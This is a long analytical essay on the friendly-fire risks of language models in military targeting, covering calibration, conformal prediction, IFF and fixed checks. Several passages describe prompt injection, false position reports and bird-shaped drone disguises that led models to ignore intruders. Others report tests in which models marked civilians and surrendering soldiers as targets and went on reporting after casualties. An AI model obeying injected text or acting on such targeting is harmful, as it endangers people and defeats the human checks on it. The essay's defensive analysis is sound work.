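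A language model can also lose an early instruction. Suppose a watch officer types at midnight that strike aircraft will return from the east after 2 a.m. By the time they do, the model's context (all the text it is working from) contains hundreds of newer messages. A mechanism called attention gives every earlier token a weight in calculating the next one. Those weights add up to a fixed total, so the newer messages may leave the officer's line with too little weight to affect the answer. The software may also have deleted the line to make room.

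The essay gives no figures on how often this error happens, but it is probably the most avoidable one. Engineers can build a short new prompt for each track with the list of returning aircraft at the top, though the list must also be correct. Observers on Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, so a model using their list would have been wrong too, even if it had overlooked nothing.

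Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learns to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston and may then do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Operators can't always see that performance has dropped. A model might likewise assess ordinary carrier landings well, because most jets return on the planned route with the right code. The jet most at risk of friendly fire might have an old code, a damaged engine and a new course that commanders have just given it to chase a drone.

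More varied training data makes such failures rarer, but no data set can cover every future battle. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of 136 scenarios drawn from wars since 1945, found that open-source models reasoned much worse when terrain was complex or one side was far stronger. Probasco and colleagues also point out that some uncertainty can't be reduced, as with the next toss of a fair coin. If a friendly jet and an enemy jet would produce the same speed, altitude and failed IFF check, no model can use those facts to tell which one it is. The correct answer is "unknown" until someone finds another source of information.

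An enemy causes the remaining error deliberately. A language model receives its instructions and data as a single stream of text, with no firm boundary between them, so a sentence planted in an intercepted message can work as an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection. An enemy can also feed in false data, such as a position report that places the returning jets 50 miles away.

In a drone simulation by Ullah and colleagues, one compromised defender sent in false positions for an intruder, and a language model acting as commander accepted at least one of them in 55 of 60 episodes. With the cheap model in command, intruders got through 12 percentage points more often than without the false reports, though the margin of error included zero. Under the same false reports, intruders got through 30 points less often with the stronger model in command than with the cheap one.

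Visual disguise worked better than false reports. Ullah and colleagues showed the models images of drones built from stuffed birds instead of the usual attack drones. When the stronger model controlled individual defenders, the share of its answers telling them to ignore intruders rose from 1 percent to 59 percent. The models also received each object's speed, and many intruders flew faster than any bird could, yet all the teams still dismissed some of these. Adding one sentence warning that intruders might be disguised as birds reduced the stronger model's figure to 0 percent, but the cheap model still ignored or downgraded about half the intruders. The experiment shows that a good model can use a warning that describes the exact disguise, but an enemy may next use a disguise that nobody has thought to warn about.

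### What the benchmarks measured

Old codes, missing data and deliberate deception are common in combat, so these errors would plausibly occur in the same situations as friendly fire. The essay makes the stronger claim that models become more dangerous as a crisis intensifies, relying mainly on two benchmarks.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each, a single model played six anonymous countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included attacks on military sites, on dual-use infrastructure such as railways, and on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. Gemini attacked at least one civilian site in 16.7 percent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA in 66.7 percent.

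These percentages do not measure the share of attacks that were unlawful. Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, and LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes, or about 1.4 percent of that maximum. Gemini averaged 0.90, or about 0.4 percent. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and the experiment did not compare the models with human players. The models are also old. Most importantly for friendly fire, the experiment did not test whether a model would misidentify a target, such as by mistaking a friendly jet for an enemy, because the list told the model when it was choosing a refugee camp.

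Drinkall found that the harm grew over time. The average expected death toll from strikes on civilian and dual-use sites, estimated from past attacks, rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. It is less clear whether the crisis caused this increase. In Elbaum and Panter's study, countries began in a neutral situation with no invasion or cyberattack, and their scores also climbed, reaching 11.1 on the last day compared with an average of 6.37. The length of the game or the choice of actions could explain both results.

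The other benchmark, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), cannot support the claim about crises. It tested 21 models on 519 separate multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Accuracy ranged from 81.1 percent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 percent for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, and no model refused more than 1.7 percent of the questions. Models were better at identifying facts than at weighing them in ambiguous situations, and some invented rules when asked to justify an action. Johns and colleagues call it premature to use general-purpose models for military decision support without extra controls, and they acknowledge that the questions do not cover uncertain sensor data or deception. A model could therefore correctly answer every question about when a crew may fire on a hostile aircraft and still misidentify the returning F/A-18 as hostile.

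Newer models have not escaped criticism. In November 2026 the testing company Vals AI published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), which covers recent systems including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro. It used three settings:

- In drone images, mostly generated from a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, models marked targets. They often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.
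- In a longer drone survey, models reported whether people were visible, and a strike followed each positive report. Most models went on reporting people after receiving images of the casualties.
- In real satellite images of Minab, many models marked the elementary school that a US strike had hit in February.

Refusals were uncommon in all three. Vals AI did not evaluate targeting accuracy or performance in real US military workflows, and its main concern was that armed groups could misuse the models. The survey still has some relevance to friendly fire because it suggests that a model might not stop after a first mistaken strike.

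None of these four studies measures friendly fire, and no newer public test appears to measure it either. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tests capabilities such as locating people from fragments of information. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that language models have entered military use much faster than anyone has learned to test them for it.

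The closest test so far is another part of the drone simulation by Ullah and colleagues. They added a bird and two civilian drones to each episode, and a defender that collided with one was lost. Over five episodes, each of three teams using the cheap model lost between 3 and 5 of its 20 defenders this way. The two teams using the stronger model lost none, but when the intruders were disguised as birds, each of those two teams lost two defenders to civilian drones. Pursuing harmless objects by mistake is an error similar to friendly fire. But the experiment included no friendly aircraft that a defender could mistake for an enemy, no IFF and no old codes, and five episodes are too few to give a reliable rate.

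### A falling rate and the comparison with crews

An error can become much rarer even if it never disappears. Suppose the expected number of friendly-fire incidents in a fleet's first year with a language model is 0.5, and that incidents happen independently. If nothing improves, the expected number over ten years is 5, and the chance of at least one is above 99 percent. If the yearly figure halves every year, the expected total stays below 1 however long the fleet operates, and the chance of ever having an incident levels off at about 63 percent. If the first-year figure is 0.05 and halves in the same way, that chance levels off below 10 percent.

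The studies suggest that error rates vary with the model and the prompt. Of Drinkall's three large language models, one attacked civilian sites in four times as many simulations as another. In the drone simulation, a better model sharply reduced losses to harmless objects, and a single sentence in the prompt undid most of the effect of a disguise. This is good evidence against the strong version of the first premise, that engineers can do nothing about the errors. It does not show that fratricide will become rarer, because assessing more friendly aircraft can offset a lower error rate.

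Progress may also be slower than in other fields. Transformer compares autonomous weapons with Waymo's driverless cars, which drove millions of miles to collect training data, were tested rigorously under human oversight, and still operate only in carefully mapped areas. Navies have plenty of records of routine carrier landings but very few of landings during a missile attack.

The essay also argues that engineers may be unable to learn from an accident. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, investigators examined the crew's stress and the design of the displays, and the Navy improved the displays. The author argues that nobody could reproduce or inspect the calculation behind a language model's fatal recommendation. Better records could partly solve this problem. Ullah and colleagues saved every model answer so that others could replay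 each episode, and a navy could save the inputs, the answers and the exact version of the model. Investigators could then rerun the case with one fact changed, though they still might not learn why the model gave that answer. Even a clearly diagnosed fault may go unrepaired, as the Patriot's well-known IFF weakness did before 2003.

The other reply to the inevitability argument is that people make these mistakes too. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians after the military misidentified them. In 1994, two trained pilots flew past the Black Hawks and still mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. If friendly fire is inevitable with a language model, it is also inevitable without one, so what matters is which arrangement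 produces fewer incidents.

A fair trial would have crews handle the same simulated landings with and without a model, include some jets with old codes, and count the friendly aircraft each group fires on, but nobody has published one. Even if the crews with the model did better on average, a fleet using one model could make the same mistake on every ship that missed the morning's code update, whereas a confused crew endangers the aircraft near its own ship.

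## Keeping the firing decision separate and checking identity independently

To prevent errors such as mislabelling a returning jet, *Hallucinating the Firing Solution* proposes keeping language models out of any path from sensor to weapon that moves too fast for a person to review their output. Models could still analyse intelligence, plan missions, manage supplies and search databases. These jobs produce information, and people can find the errors in it before anyone acts on them.

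The proposal would still allow AI in weapons, and older software could still classify tracks. Separating the language model from the firing decision removes one source of error but leaves others, such as those behind the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which involved no language model.

The line between a search and a firing decision depends more on the time available to check the model's answer than on the subject of the question. Suppose an officer asks a model which friendly units are within five kilometres of a bridge. In strike planning this is a search, because the planner has hours to radio the units. If artillery must fire within two minutes, the answer practically settles whether to shoot.

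Even a delay of hours doesn't guarantee that anyone will check for errors. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo was an analysis with no direct link to a weapon, but it still nearly led to a boarding. The outdated record of the Minab school went uncorrected for years. Separation works only if someone is assigned to check for errors and planners can't use the output until that check is finished.

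Commercial products make it harder to keep the firing decision separate. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, draft courses of action and send commands directly to an uncrewed vehicle. They want developers to limit each language model to a defined set of tested tasks, because operators will otherwise use it for others. Engineers can enforce part of this limit through permissions that let the model's account read the track database but not change an identity or send a message to a weapon. These permissions hold whatever the model writes, but an operator can still read a wrong answer and type it in by hand.

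### Ranking, summarising and writing code

Some uses sit close enough to the boundary that a job title won't settle which side they are on.

If a model only ranks 200 vehicles that other software and staff have already confirmed as hostile, a bad ranking wastes missiles but cannot add a friendly vehicle to the list. If the model ranks all 500 vehicles in the area and staff attack from the top until time runs out, a high rank has the same effect as a hostile label. Ranking stays outside the firing decision only if every vehicle passes one identity check before it reaches the list and another before staff fire on it.

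It is harder to say whether a model that only summarises a track is separate from the firing decision. A summary such as "Fast, descending, no IFF reply" makes no recommendation, but it may be all that an officer with 60 seconds reads. If it omits that the ship's IFF equipment is faulty, it is misleading even though every word is true. Having the model explain its reasons may not help. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models' stated reasons did not reflect how they had reached their answers, and other research in which such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice.

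Designers should therefore treat a summary as part of the firing decision in air defence, but in strike planning they can keep it separate, provided the reviewer opens the underlying record. They can also copy the IFF status, the time of the last update and the nearest friendly unit directly from the database and display them above the model's text, so that they appear even if the summary omits them.

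If a model is used only to write the code that sorts tracks, it is not running when a missile is fired. Its errors are in ordinary software, which engineers can read line by line and test against thousands of recorded tracks. This makes generated code safer, in principle, than asking a model about each track. A plausible error is a line that treats an empty IFF field as a refusal to reply, much as the Patriot computer treated the lack of a reply from the Tornado as evidence against it. One test with IFF switched off would expose the fault, but if nobody runs that test, every ship that installs the update will have it. If a crew can request a new sorting rule and have it running within an hour, they have skipped the testing that makes generated code safer.

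### Checks the model cannot overrule

A fixed check is ordinary software or a procedure that takes no input from the language model and can block a hostile label or a shot. The main candidates use live friendly positions, identification friend or foe (IFF), no-fire areas or a rule about missing data.

Each friendly vehicle works out its position by satellite navigation and broadcasts it. Before a shot, software compares the aim point with every reported position and blocks the attack if a friendly vehicle is too close. This can save a tank that looks hostile through a gunsight, but it can't protect a unit with no transmitter, a broken radio or a jammed signal. Delayed reports are also a problem, because a vehicle driving at 40 kilometres an hour travels two kilometres in three minutes.

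In a variant called "don't shoot me," the shooter broadcasts the position it is about to attack, and any friendly unit there replies. The Defense Science Board (1996) wanted the Pentagon to try this on the radios that carry Link 16, but it would work only if replies arrived within a few seconds.

An identification friend or foe (IFF) query identifies a friend that has a working transponder and the current codes. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, an enemy can jam the exchange, copy or guess a valid reply, or send queries that trick friendly aircraft into revealing themselves. Some American pilots in Vietnam feared such queries and switched off their transponders as they entered enemy airspace. Encryption makes replies harder to forge, but someone has to deliver the codes to every aircraft and battery on time.

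**No-fire areas** protect everyone inside them, with or without identification equipment. They fail when the map is out of date or when friendly troops cross the boundary. Air defenders similarly keep friendly aircraft out of the airspace that missiles defend, except for corridors used by departing and returning aircraft. An enemy can find a corridor by watching who uses it, so commanders have to keep moving the corridors, and a crew may miss any of these changes.

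Trials in the early 1990s put fighters and missile batteries in the same airspace. The Defense Science Board noted that simulated friendly fire exceeded 30 percent in some of them, but it did not take the absolute figure seriously because crews had not practised operating this way. The opposite policy had worked in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot batteries had standing orders not to fire at aircraft. No ground-based weapon shot down a friendly aircraft in that war, even though many friendly aircraft strayed into the Army's air defence areas. But Patriot contributed almost nothing to defence against aircraft, which was acceptable only because Iraq's air force hardly attacked.

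If the codes are missing, the IFF equipment is faulty or the last position update is too old, software may label a track friendly or unknown, but never hostile. Under this rule, a hostile label requires positive evidence of an enemy.

American fighter pilots followed a rule of this kind in the 1991 Gulf War. Before firing beyond visual range, they needed three things: no friendly IFF reply, a positive sign of an enemy such as signals from a hostile radar, and agreement from an outside source such as a radar aircraft. No aircraft was lost to friendly fire. The rule also kept the Navy's F/A-18s from firing at that range because they lacked the necessary equipment, and the Pentagon later budgeted more than $200 million to fit IFF interrogators to 450 of them. Positive evidence can also mislead. Syria, an ally in that war, had the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and France and Iraq flew the same French-made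 jets.

In wartime, carrier crews assume the opposite, that an approaching aircraft is hostile until it is shown to be friendly or at least harmless, because a single attacker could put the ship out of action. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide* contrasts this with wide-area defence, where another layer of weapons can deal with an intruder that the first lets through. A strict missing-data rule would therefore reverse a carrier's normal practice, and the crew would hold fire on some missiles they had not identified.

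Blocking the label might not be enough. The crew of USS Gettysburg fired on the returning jets even though it had tagged them as unknown, not hostile. To prevent that, the rule would have to block the shot as well, and captains would surely demand an override.

### Evidence from tests and wars

The best general study of these checks is *Who Goes There* (1993), which Congress requested from its Office of Technology Assessment after friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. *Who Goes There* concluded that better technology and training could reduce friendly fire but not eliminate it. It included an Army breakdown of 58 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam in which troops had fired directly at their own side. Poor coordination accounted for 45 percent, misidentification for 26 percent and inexperience for 19 percent, with the rest unexplained.

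Perfect IFF could prevent more than the quarter of such incidents that these figures might suggest, because most incidents have several causes in a row, and breaking the sequence at any point can be enough. In one computer simulation of land combat, perfect knowledge of friendly positions eliminated fratricide, and so did perfect IFF. If a position tracker and an IFF set would each prevent 75 percent of incidents on its own, their benefits could not be added together, because they would prevent many of the same incidents. The simulation gives an upper limit, since nobody has fielded a perfect version of either.

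A check must be more reliable if it replaces existing procedures than if it adds to them. The Office of Technology Assessment considered 90 percent reliability adequate for one last check but "disastrous" for a replacement. Suppose that eyesight and procedure miss one mistaken target in 100. An extra check that catches 90 percent of those misses reduces the rate to one in 1,000. If the new check replaces eyesight and procedure instead, it misses one in ten.

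The Battlefield Combat Identification System was the US Army's attempt to give tanks their own IFF. When a gunner aimed at a vehicle, the system queried it by radio beam, and a transponder on a friendly vehicle replied automatically. The gunner then saw and heard whether the target was a friend or unknown. The beam had to be narrow, about one degree, because a wide one could draw a reply from a friendly vehicle near the target. It reached about five kilometres in clear weather.

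The Army announced in 1995 that the system had met or exceeded its performance requirements, according to Airforce Technology. It later fielded 1,200 sets with one division, but production ended in 2003 because each installation cost about $100,000. At that price, equipping the roughly 14,000 vehicles counted by the Defense Science Board would cost $1.4 billion, excluding allied vehicles. Buying fewer sets would save money but reduce protection disproportionately. If half the vehicles had one and they met at random, both shooter and target would be equipped in only a quarter of encounters. The cancellation is therefore evidence about the system's price, but little evidence about whether it would have prevented deaths.

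**Position tracking.** The Defense Science Board heard that the Pentagon was spending 10 to 20 times as much on general knowledge of the battlefield as on identification in the narrow sense, and agreed with that emphasis. The best-known product is Blue Force Tracking, which shows friendly vehicles as icons on a digital map. Nextgov's *Friendly fire system hailed* (2003) reported that the system worked well enough in the 2003 invasion of Iraq for the Pentagon to plan an expansion.

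The formal test never took place because the unit assigned to it had gone to war. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, accepted smaller trials and wartime experience instead, and its *Force XXI Battle Command, Brigade and Below/Blue Force Tracker (FBCB2/BFT) Block I* rated the system effective. Wartime use can show that equipment works in the field, but nobody can count the friendly-fire attacks it prevented without a matching force that lacks it.

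According to DOT&E, the tracker was originally meant to give higher headquarters a broad picture. Such a picture need not be precise or recent enough for a gunner about to fire. In 2003 trials of the related ground network, more than 90 percent of command messages arrived, but the network could not reliably pass map graphics to another Army system. If commanders send no-fire areas as graphics, the same weakness could leave a battery without them.

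Reliability was still a problem years later. In a user test in fiscal year 2011, DOT&E found that an upgraded tracker averaged 275 hours between essential failures, against a requirement of 700. At that rate, about 23 of every 100 vehicles would have at least one such failure during a 72-hour mission, though some of these failures might not stop the position reports. The Army required only 290 hours for the successor, and most versions missed that too. Software caused 58 percent of the successor's failures.

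Mode 5, the newer encrypted IFF mode for aircraft and ships, also had a slow start. In *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, DOT&E warned that the services were buying equipment separately, and that some of it might not work together or prevent fratricide. DOT&E reported that later tests produced nonexistent aircraft and swapped tracks, and that reliability fell short of the requirement. It also noted that an enemy might be able to forge the basic reply, and that nobody had yet tested the fix.

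The equipment then improved. According to DOT&E, the Navy approved full production in July 2012 after the main components met their performance thresholds. In June 2013 American and allied forces spent two weeks off the US East Coast testing sets from several manufacturers, and DOT&E found that the sets it listed could query and answer one another. The test didn't measure what share of friendly aircraft a tired crew would misidentify in combat, and 11 years later Gettysburg's display was omitting Mode 5 replies.

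A widely repeated claim about the 1991 Gulf War is weak evidence that data links prevent friendly fire. Route Fifty's *Systems help avert friendly fire deaths* (2003) reports that pilots whose aircraft carried Link 16 suffered no friendly-fire deaths in that war, but pilots without Link 16 did just as well, since no aircraft of any kind was lost to friendly fire.

### When one fault defeats several checks

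Adding checks multiplies the protection only if they fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system labels 1 percent of friendly objects hostile and a reviewer misses 5 percent of those errors:

1% × 5% = 0.05%

Out of 10,000 friendly objects, five would get past both. Now suppose that the IFF feed is dead. The system still mislabels 1 percent, but the reviewer checks those labels against the same feed, sees the same absence of a reply and misses 80 percent of the errors:

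1% × 80% = 0.8%

Eighty friendly objects get through instead of five, although the reviewer is as careful as before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

Such a fault can account for most of the surviving errors even if it is rare. If the feed is down 5 percent of the time, the average error rate is 0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 0.8%, or about 0.09 percent, and almost half of the surviving errors occur during outages. This estimate is probably too low, because a system that uses IFF will also make more mistakes without it. If the system's own error rate rises from 1 to 5 percent during an outage, the average rises to about 0.25 percent, and outages account for four-fifths of the surviving errors. A test run only with working equipment would measure 0.05 percent and miss most of the risk.

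A further check helps if it is independent. A friendly-position feed that misses one error in ten would cut the outage figure from 0.8 percent to 0.08 percent. If the fault that disables IFF also disables the position feed, the figure stays at 0.8 percent. On Gettysburg, the data link and IFF were both failing on the same night.

Two checks can look independent on a diagram and still share a part. Position trackers and "don't shoot me" replies both rely on satellite navigation, so jamming could disable both. The Defense Science Board considered GPS good value for combat identification but wanted some layers of protection to work without it. Designers can trace each check back to its sensors, radios, power supply, codes, databases and any language model it uses, and look for anything that appears twice. If the same model summarises the track for the operator and prepares the notes for the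 reviewer, one omission can mislead both.

The missing-data rule is the check best suited to cases where the IFF feed has failed, because it doesn't depend on the feed, but the software has to detect the failure first. To test the feed, a ship could query one of its own helicopters, with a transponder known to be working, every few minutes. If no reply came, the software would apply the rule to every track until IFF was working again. An intermittent fault, like those on Gettysburg, could still occur between two queries and go undetected.

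## Making the model flag what it does not know

The missing-data rule covers gaps that ordinary software can detect, such as an empty IFF field. Many tracks are hard to identify even when no data is missing. A jet's speed, height and course may fit a friend and an enemy equally well, or two sensors may give conflicting readings. To catch these cases, the model would have to flag uncertain identifications, either by attaching a confidence figure to its label or by giving no identity.

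### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right at that confidence. If a model labels 100 tracks with 90 percent confidence and 90 of the labels are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. To measure calibration over all levels, testers sort the answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

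**ECE = Σ (nᵢ ÷ n) × |cᵢ − aᵢ|**

Here n is the number of answers, nᵢ the number in bin i, cᵢ their average confidence and aᵢ the share that are right. Suppose a model labels 100 tracks at 90 percent confidence and gets 70 right, then labels another 100 at 60 percent and gets 60 right. The first bin is off by 0.2 and the second by 0, so the ECE is 0.1, where 0 is a perfect score.

Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure has an ugly name, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), but a simple meaning. Pick one correct answer and one wrong answer at random, and call their confidence figures R and W. The AUROC is the chance that the correct answer has the higher figure, with a tie counting as half:

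**AUROC = P(R > W) + ½ P(R = W)**

A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

A system can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If 20 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, a program that reports a 2 percent chance of hostility for every track, without examining any of them, has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But it never ranks an enemy above a friend. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the equivalent example of a language model that answers 30 percent of questions correctly and reports 30 percent confidence on all of them.

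### A hostile label that is wrong half the time

Now take a system that does look at the tracks. It labels 95 percent of the hostile ones correctly and mislabels only 2 percent of friends. With 20 hostile tracks and 980 friendly ones, it produces:

- 20 × 0.95 = 19 correct hostile labels
- 980 × 0.02 = 19.6 friends labelled hostile

Of about 39 hostile labels, 19 are correct, or 49 percent. The system is accurate on each kind of track, but there are so many friendly tracks that even a small error rate produces about as many false hostile labels as correct ones.

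The confidence figure on the screen may be much higher than the share of hostile labels that are correct in the field. Testers often build a test set with equal numbers of hostile and friendly tracks, because hostile examples are scarce and they want enough to measure. With 500 of each, the same system correctly labels 475 hostile tracks and mislabels 10 friendly tracks as hostile, so 98 percent of its hostile labels are right. If engineers calibrate it on that set, it will display "hostile, 98 percent" in the field for labels that are right half the time.

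They can correct for this if they know the real mix of hostile and friendly tracks. A hostile label multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 0.95 ÷ 0.02, or 47.5. Starting from odds of 20 to 980, that gives 0.97 to 1, or the 49 percent above. But the mix changes from hour to hour. During a heavy raid with as many missiles as friendly aircraft in the air, 98 percent of hostile labels would be correct. At one hostile track to 4,000 friendly ones, roughly the ratio of missiles to coalition sorties in 2003, about 1 percent would be correct.

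An overall calibration score can hide poor calibration on hostile labels. In the field, this system's expected calibration error is only about 0.06, because 96 percent of its labels are "friendly" and nearly all of those are right. The system's confidence in its hostile labels is off by 49 percentage points, but there are so few of them that they contribute less than a third of the score. Anyone buying such a system should ask for the calibration of its hostile labels alone, measured at several mixes of friend and enemy.

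### Where a confidence figure comes from

The easiest method is to prompt the model to state its confidence as a percentage with each label. This works with any commercial model because it requires no access to the model's internal calculations. But the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, so the percentage may not match how often its labels are correct.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the prompt ends with "Identity:" and the model assigns 0.7 to "hostile" and 0.2 to "unknown", engineers can read 0.7 as its confidence in "hostile". Companies often withhold these probabilities for their best models.

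A third signal is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. If it answers "hostile" eight times out of ten, the agreement is 80 percent. Ten answers take ten times as much computing as a single answer, and this method misses errors that the model makes every time.

Engineers can then recalibrate any of these signals on held-out data, meaning cases with known answers that were not used in training. If labels with 95 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time, the software displays 70 whenever the model produces 95. The held-out tracks have to resemble those the system will process in use, since the misleading 98 percent above came from a calibration done correctly but on the wrong mix of tracks.

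Conformal prediction goes further and offers a guarantee. Instead of one label with a percentage, it returns a set of labels that contains the true one at least, say, 90 percent of the time. The steps are:

1. Collect tracks with known identities, for instance 99 of them.
2. Score how badly the true label fits the model's output for each track. One minus the probability that the model gave to the true label will do.
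3. Sort the scores from best to worst fit and take the 90th as the limit. In general, for N tracks and a tolerated miss rate ε, the position is (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.
4. For a new track, keep every label whose score is within the limit.

The method returns "friend" alone for a clear track and "friend or hostile" for a doubtful one, which serves as the flag. It works with any model, although with a bad one it will return both labels most of the time. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses it to decide when to warn of danger in flight tests while keeping the rate of missed warnings below a chosen level.

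The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new track and the 99 old ones were equally likely to have arrived in any order. An enemy who changes tactics after the calibration breaks this assumption. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, also points out that the guarantee holds only on average. A system that is right on 900 of 1,000 tracks could still be wrong on all 30 that are friendly aircraft with dead transponders.

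Smaller changes can break it too. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions and the trained models the same and changed only the temperature setting and the precision of the stored numbers, which engineers often reduce to save memory. Against a target of 90 percent, eight small models averaged 90.2 percent on a hard multiple-choice test when the settings matched those used in calibration. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9 percent and the worst case to 50.8 percent. A navy that calibrates a model in a data centre and then compresses it to fit on a ship's computer would be making this kind of change.

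The remedy Doula and Mühlhäuser describe is to calibrate under every setting the system might use and adopt the most cautious limit. The guarantee then holds for all those settings, but the prediction sets get larger, so the crew sees "friend or hostile" more often. The method also requires a list of conditions to calibrate for, and no such list exists for everything an enemy might do.

Detecting a change in the data does not reveal how much damage it does. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Standard tests detected the shift in all eight. Coverage, the share of prediction sets containing the right answer, dropped by less than 1 percent in some tasks and by more than 70 percent in others. The strength of the detected shift barely predicted the size of the drop. The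 study did not test language models, but conformal prediction's coverage guarantee rests on the same assumption when applied to them.

### How well current models know their limits

The 2026 tests used general questions, mathematics and document research. None used radar tracks, so the results can indicate how far to trust a model's confidence in general, but not exactly how reliable that confidence would be on a ship.

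Most of the studies found overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models, like people, were overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. This is an awkward pattern for targeting because mistaken shots are unlikely on easy tracks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98 percent confidence but was right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated but became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

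ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which worsens with poor calibration and poor discrimination alike. Guessing at random among four options and honestly reporting 25 percent scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than honest guessing, the worst being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

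Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, so a small model chosen because it can run on a ship without a data link may also be worse at estimating whether its answers are right. But on benchmark questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, the better models mostly marked their answers as guesses. It is therefore at least possible for a model to detect that it lacks the information it needs.

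Overconfidence is often the easier fault to repair. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to resolve each of 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 62 percent, but it resolved 10 percent, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513. Its AUROC was 0.714, meaning it tended to give higher estimates to the conjectures it resolved. Engineers could make such estimates useful by scaling them down.

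Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared two signals directly, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, all fairly old or small by now. The ranges run across the four:

| Signal | ECE before recalibration | ECE after recalibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
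| Stated confidence | 0.16–0.27 | about 0.03 or less | 0.53–0.60 |
| Token probability | 0.24–0.39 | 0.03–0.11 | 0.63–0.75 |

The 0.16–0.27 for stated confidence was measured before correction and the 0.03–0.11 for token probability after it, so the two ranges do not show that token probabilities are far better calibrated. Before correction, token probability was mostly the worse calibrated of the two, and afterwards both were decent. The lasting difference is in the last column, where stated confidence was only slightly better than a coin toss at separating right answers from wrong ones.

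Recalibration cannot improve the AUROC, which depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. For example, turning every confidence score of 95 into a 70 and every 90 into a 60 changes the scores but leaves the answers in the same order.

Grimbly tested seven open models on school and university questions in English and in 16 African languages, where they were much less accurate. It measured what share of the African-language questions each model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, before its error rate rose above its English one. The average was 7.6 percent. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.43 to about 0.05, but on held-out questions the answerable share stayed near 7.5 percent. If confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the share would have been 51 percent.

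A navy might similarly ask what share of tracks the software can label while keeping its errors below a fixed limit. That number is more useful than an ECE. Grimbly's results also suggest measuring it on difficult tracks, because confidence poorly separated right answers from wrong ones on hard questions in English too, with an AUROC of 0.54 on the hardest tenth.

Making models more capable may not be enough to make them flag what they do not know. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that calibration can worsen after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Developers could also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, but buyers would have to ask for this.

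### Getting a model to decline

A model can also flag doubt by declining to make an identification. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o got 63.7 percent of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could decline, it declined 56.6 percent of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1 percent.

The wording of the instruction greatly affects how often a model answers. In *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini answered 29 percent of questions and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2 percent when told simply to say "I don't know" if uncertain. A longer prompt asked for a confidence figure, announced a score for right, wrong and declined answers, and added principles about honesty. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56 percent of questions and got 36 percent of those answers wrong, compared with 53 percent wrong with no special instructions. Keeping only GPT-5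 mini's answers above a cut-off on stated confidence did slightly better, with 32 percent wrong at the same number of answers.

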